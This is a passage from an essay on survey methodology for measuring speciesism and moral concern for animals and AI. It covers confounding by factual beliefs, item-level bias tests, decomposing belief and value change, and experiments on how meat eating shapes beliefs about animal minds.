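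A different kind of error could produce a coefficient as large as the observed one. Caviola and colleagues told participants to be as accurate as possible, as in a biology quiz, but acknowledge that people's intuitive, biased impressions of animals may still affect how they treat animals. A participant might write that pigs suffer almost as much as dogs because she knows this is the correct answer, then donate based on a feeling that pigs don't mind much. If quiz answers correlate at only .5 with the impressions people act on, and those impressions completely determine donations, the false coefficient rises to about .47, slightly more than the researchers found. That assumption is also extreme, since donations surely have other causes, but the calculation shows that the result depends on whether the quiz measured the beliefs that guided the donations.

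The order of the questions could have had the opposite effect. Participants rated the animals after dividing the points, so someone who had given pigs few points might have lowered her rating of their suffering to justify that choice. Controlling for that rating would then remove part of the difference that her moral attitude caused.

In a fifth study, Caviola and colleagues asked 99 students at a British university to choose between giving feedback to a charity for homeless people and giving it to a campaign for legal rights for chimpanzees. Each extra point on the Speciesism Scale multiplied the odds of choosing the homeless charity by 3.43, after they controlled for beliefs about intelligence and suffering. But one of the scale's six items is about whether chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, so the score already included an opinion on the campaign. The analysis also did not control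 for beliefs about what each charity was likely to achieve. A student who values chimpanzees highly may still choose the homeless charity because they doubt that a court will ever grant chimpanzees rights.

Researchers can reduce random error by asking several questions about each belief and using a structural equation model, which estimates the underlying belief and controls for that rather than for the answers themselves. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this approach. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with several plausible values for the reliability of the belief measure and report how low the reliability would have to be for the result to disappear. Neither method helps with beliefs the survey didn't measure.

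### Testing single items

A total score can hide one or two badly confounded items. To find them, researchers look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same level of the latent trait give different answers to an item. Suppose that an answer depends on a factual belief as well as the trait:

answer = *λ* × trait + *β* × factual belief + error.

The loading *λ* is the trait's influence on the answer to an item, and *β* is the belief's influence. If the belief doesn't affect the answer, *β* is 0. If *β* is 0.3, with beliefs measured in standard deviations, two people with the same trait whose beliefs are two standard deviations apart will differ by 0.6 points on that item, on average. If a six-item scale has two such items and *β* is 0 for the other four, their mean scores across the items will differ by 0.2 points on average.

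To test the circus item, a researcher could ask respondents how well they think circuses treat their animals, and score the moral trait from anchor items, which don't depend on this belief. She would then compare the circus answers of people who have the same anchor score but different beliefs about treatment. The averages below are invented, and higher answers mean that circuses are more acceptable.

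| Score on the anchor items | Think circuses treat animals badly | Think circuses treat animals well |
|---|---|---|
| Low speciesism | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| High | 4.5 | 5.1 |

At every level of speciesism, people who believe circus animals are treated well find circuses more acceptable, so the item is confounded. The gap is smaller among highly speciesist people, perhaps because they care less how the animals feel. A regression can test both patterns, using the anchor score, the belief and the product of the two as predictors. A nonzero coefficient for the belief indicates a gap between people with the same anchor score, and a nonzero coefficient for the product shows that the gap changes with speciesism.

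The test requires anchor items that are free of the confound. Suppose five of six items have a *β* of 0.3 and the sixth has a *β* of 0. If the researcher uses the average of the five as her anchor, that average includes 0.3 times the belief. Among people with the same anchor score, those whose belief is one standard deviation higher will score 0.3 lower on the sixth item. That item will look biased, and she may well delete it even though it is the only one free of the confound. If all six items have the same *β*, none will look biased. The test can therefore show that items differ in how much they depend on a belief, but not that a whole scale is unaffected by that belief.

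Items that stipulate equal suffering are the best candidates for anchors, though only if respondents accept the stipulation.

Random error in the anchors can also produce a false result. If the trait and the belief correlate at .3 and the anchor score has a reliability of .7, a clean item with a loading of 1 will appear to have a *β* of about 0.10. This happens for the same reason that controlling for a rough belief measure leaves a false correlation. Researchers should therefore focus on large effects and, if possible, estimate the trait as a latent variable.

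A related method tests whether items work alike across whole groups. In *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine seeing someone beat a pet, a farm animal or a protected animal. They required the loadings to be equal across the three groups, and then also the intercepts, which are the answers expected from people at the same level of the latent traits. A belief that moves everyone's answer to an item up or down would appear as a difference in intercepts. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index by .008, less than the usual limit of .01, so the researchers concluded that the items worked alike. However, the chi-square test was significant (*p* < .001), which is evidence against that conclusion. With 734 degrees of freedom, one item that behaves differently can easily go unnoticed in an index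 for the whole model, so it is worth checking the items one by one.

A test for factual confounds has to compare people who hold different factual beliefs. The Tenerife team compared people who had read about different animals, but surveys on AI include suitable groups. Of the 1,099 Americans whom the Sentience Institute surveyed in late 2024, about 385 thought sentient AI was possible and about 275 thought it wasn't. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between these two groups is about 0.23 points, so a gap of 0.6 would be easy to detect. The 40% who weren't sure should form a third group, because adding them to either of the others would make the comparison less clear.

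### Separating changes in belief from changes in values

A rise in concern for AI between two surveys can come from changes in beliefs or in values. If the researcher asked about both each time, she can divide the rise between them. In the model *p* × *w* (probability of sentience times moral weight), the change for one person is

change in *pw* = average *w* × change in *p* + average *p* × change in *w*.

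Each average is over the two surveys. Suppose that someone's *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while her *w* falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Her concern rises by 0.08, from 0.12 to 0.20. The change in belief contributes 0.55 × 0.2 = +0.11, and the change in values contributes 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. A researcher who saw only the overall increase might report that she had become more compassionate towards machines, when she had become slightly less so.

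Taking the averages avoids an arbitrary choice between the two years' values. With the first year's *w* and the second year's *p*, the contributions would be +0.12 and −0.04. With the second year's *w* and the first year's *p*, they would be +0.10 and −0.02. In all three versions, the two contributions add up to 0.08.

Most surveys question different people each time, so researchers have to work with the averages for the whole population. They then need to know how *p* and *w* vary together, because

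average of *pw* = average *p* × average *w* + covariance of *p* and *w*.

Suppose the averages of *p* and *w* are both 0.5 in two successive surveys. In the first, beliefs and values are unrelated, and average concern is 0.25. By the second, the public has split equally into enthusiasts with 0.8 for both and sceptics with 0.2 for both. Average concern is now (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, although neither average has changed. The increase comes from the covariance between *p* and *w*. Researchers can calculate it if every respondent answers both questions, but not if they put the factual question to one half of the sample and the moral question to the other.

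Surveying the same people again avoids this difficulty, since the researcher can divide each person's change and then average the results. But some people drop out, and the first survey may have made those who stay more interested in AI.

What people picture when they read "AI" can change between survey waves, a problem that surveys about pigs hardly have. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023. Someone who pictured a voice assistant in 2021 may have pictured a chatbot in 2023. Her *p* would then rise because she was judging a different machine, even if she hadn't changed her mind about any particular one. Her *w* could also change if she thinks the suffering of a more intelligent being matters more.

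Researchers can detect this by also asking about one or two systems described in exactly the same words every time, such as a voice assistant that sets alarms and answers simple questions, or an exact digital copy of a human brain. If the ratings of those systems stay the same while the ratings of "AI" rise, people are probably thinking of different machines when they read "AI". If all the ratings rise together, a general change in beliefs or values is more likely. However, people may come to interpret even a fixed description differently. For example, someone who has started talking to a chatbot every day may imagine the voice assistant as cleverer than the words suggest.

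### When moral attitudes shape factual beliefs

Experiments on eating meat suggest that moral attitudes can influence factual beliefs, whereas all these methods treat factual beliefs as something separate that distorts a measure of moral attitudes. In *The Role of Meat Consumption in the Denial of Moral Status and Mind to Meat Animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt obliged to show moral concern for fewer animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef affected the mental capacities they attributed to the cow only indirectly, through the lower moral status. Survey designers usually assume the reverse order, in which people first decide what an animal can feel and then how much it matters.

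Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) changed people's motives more directly in *Don't Mind Meat?* Meat eaters credited an animal with less mind when the researchers reminded them that it would suffer and die for food. In another experiment, people who expected to eat meat in a few minutes attributed less mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit. Neither the reminder nor the expected meal gave people new information about the animal's mind, so something else must have changed their beliefs. Bastian and colleagues think it was the discomfort of eating something that can suffer.

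Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) described an unfamiliar animal, a tree kangaroo, and randomly chose which participants would read that local people ate it. Those participants thought it less capable of suffering, and this reduced their moral concern. Whether anyone had killed the animal made no difference. Because the animal was unfamiliar and the assignment was random, the result can't be explained by what people had already learned about which animals are food, or by any tendency of farmers to choose docile animals that seem less intelligent.

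People can also accept that an animal has a mind but give that fact less moral weight. *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016) reports that people treated intelligence as a reason for moral concern when they judged unfamiliar animals, but gave it less weight when they judged pigs. In the model, their interest in eating pork lowered *w* but did not change *p*. A questionnaire with separate factual and moral questions would detect this. It would be less able to detect the effect of people's interests in the other experiments, where their answers to the factual question had already changed to suit those interests.

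Controlling for factual beliefs may then remove part of the attitude itself. Suppose that a speciesist attitude one standard deviation stronger reduces donations to animals by 0.3 standard deviations directly. It also makes people deny animals' minds more, by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of denial reduces donations by a further 0.4. The total effect of the attitude is

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

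A researcher who controls for beliefs about minds will report only the 0.3. She will remove 40% of the effect as a factual confound, although in this example the attitude caused the whole effect.

The data would be the same if people had first come to doubt animals' minds, for example at school, and those doubts had made them more speciesist. In that case 0.3 would be correct and 0.5 too high. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that their donation study can't show whether speciesism leads people to think less of animals' minds or the other way round. Researchers who don't know the direction should report the result both with and without the control. If each influences the other, the effect of the attitude probably lies between the two figures.

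Experiments are the best way to find the direction of causation between factual beliefs and moral judgements. A researcher can give a random half of her participants good evidence about pigs' capacity for pain and see whether their moral judgements change. She can also give a random half a reason to want a factual belief to be false, as Bastian and colleagues did, and see whether the belief changes. Both effects may exist, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

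Researchers can also pay some respondents for correct answers, which gives them less reason to believe whatever suits them, and compare their answers with those of respondents paid a fixed amount. If the reward raises meat eaters' estimates of what pigs can do but not vegetarians', meat eaters had probably been underestimating pigs because it suited them. This works for questions with known answers, such as whether pigs can learn to recognise individual people. It doesn't work directly for whether an AI system can suffer, because nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers could instead pay for accurate predictions of what a panel of consciousness scientists would answer, but a respondent who thinks the scientists are wrong would then win the money by reporting a belief she doesn't hold.
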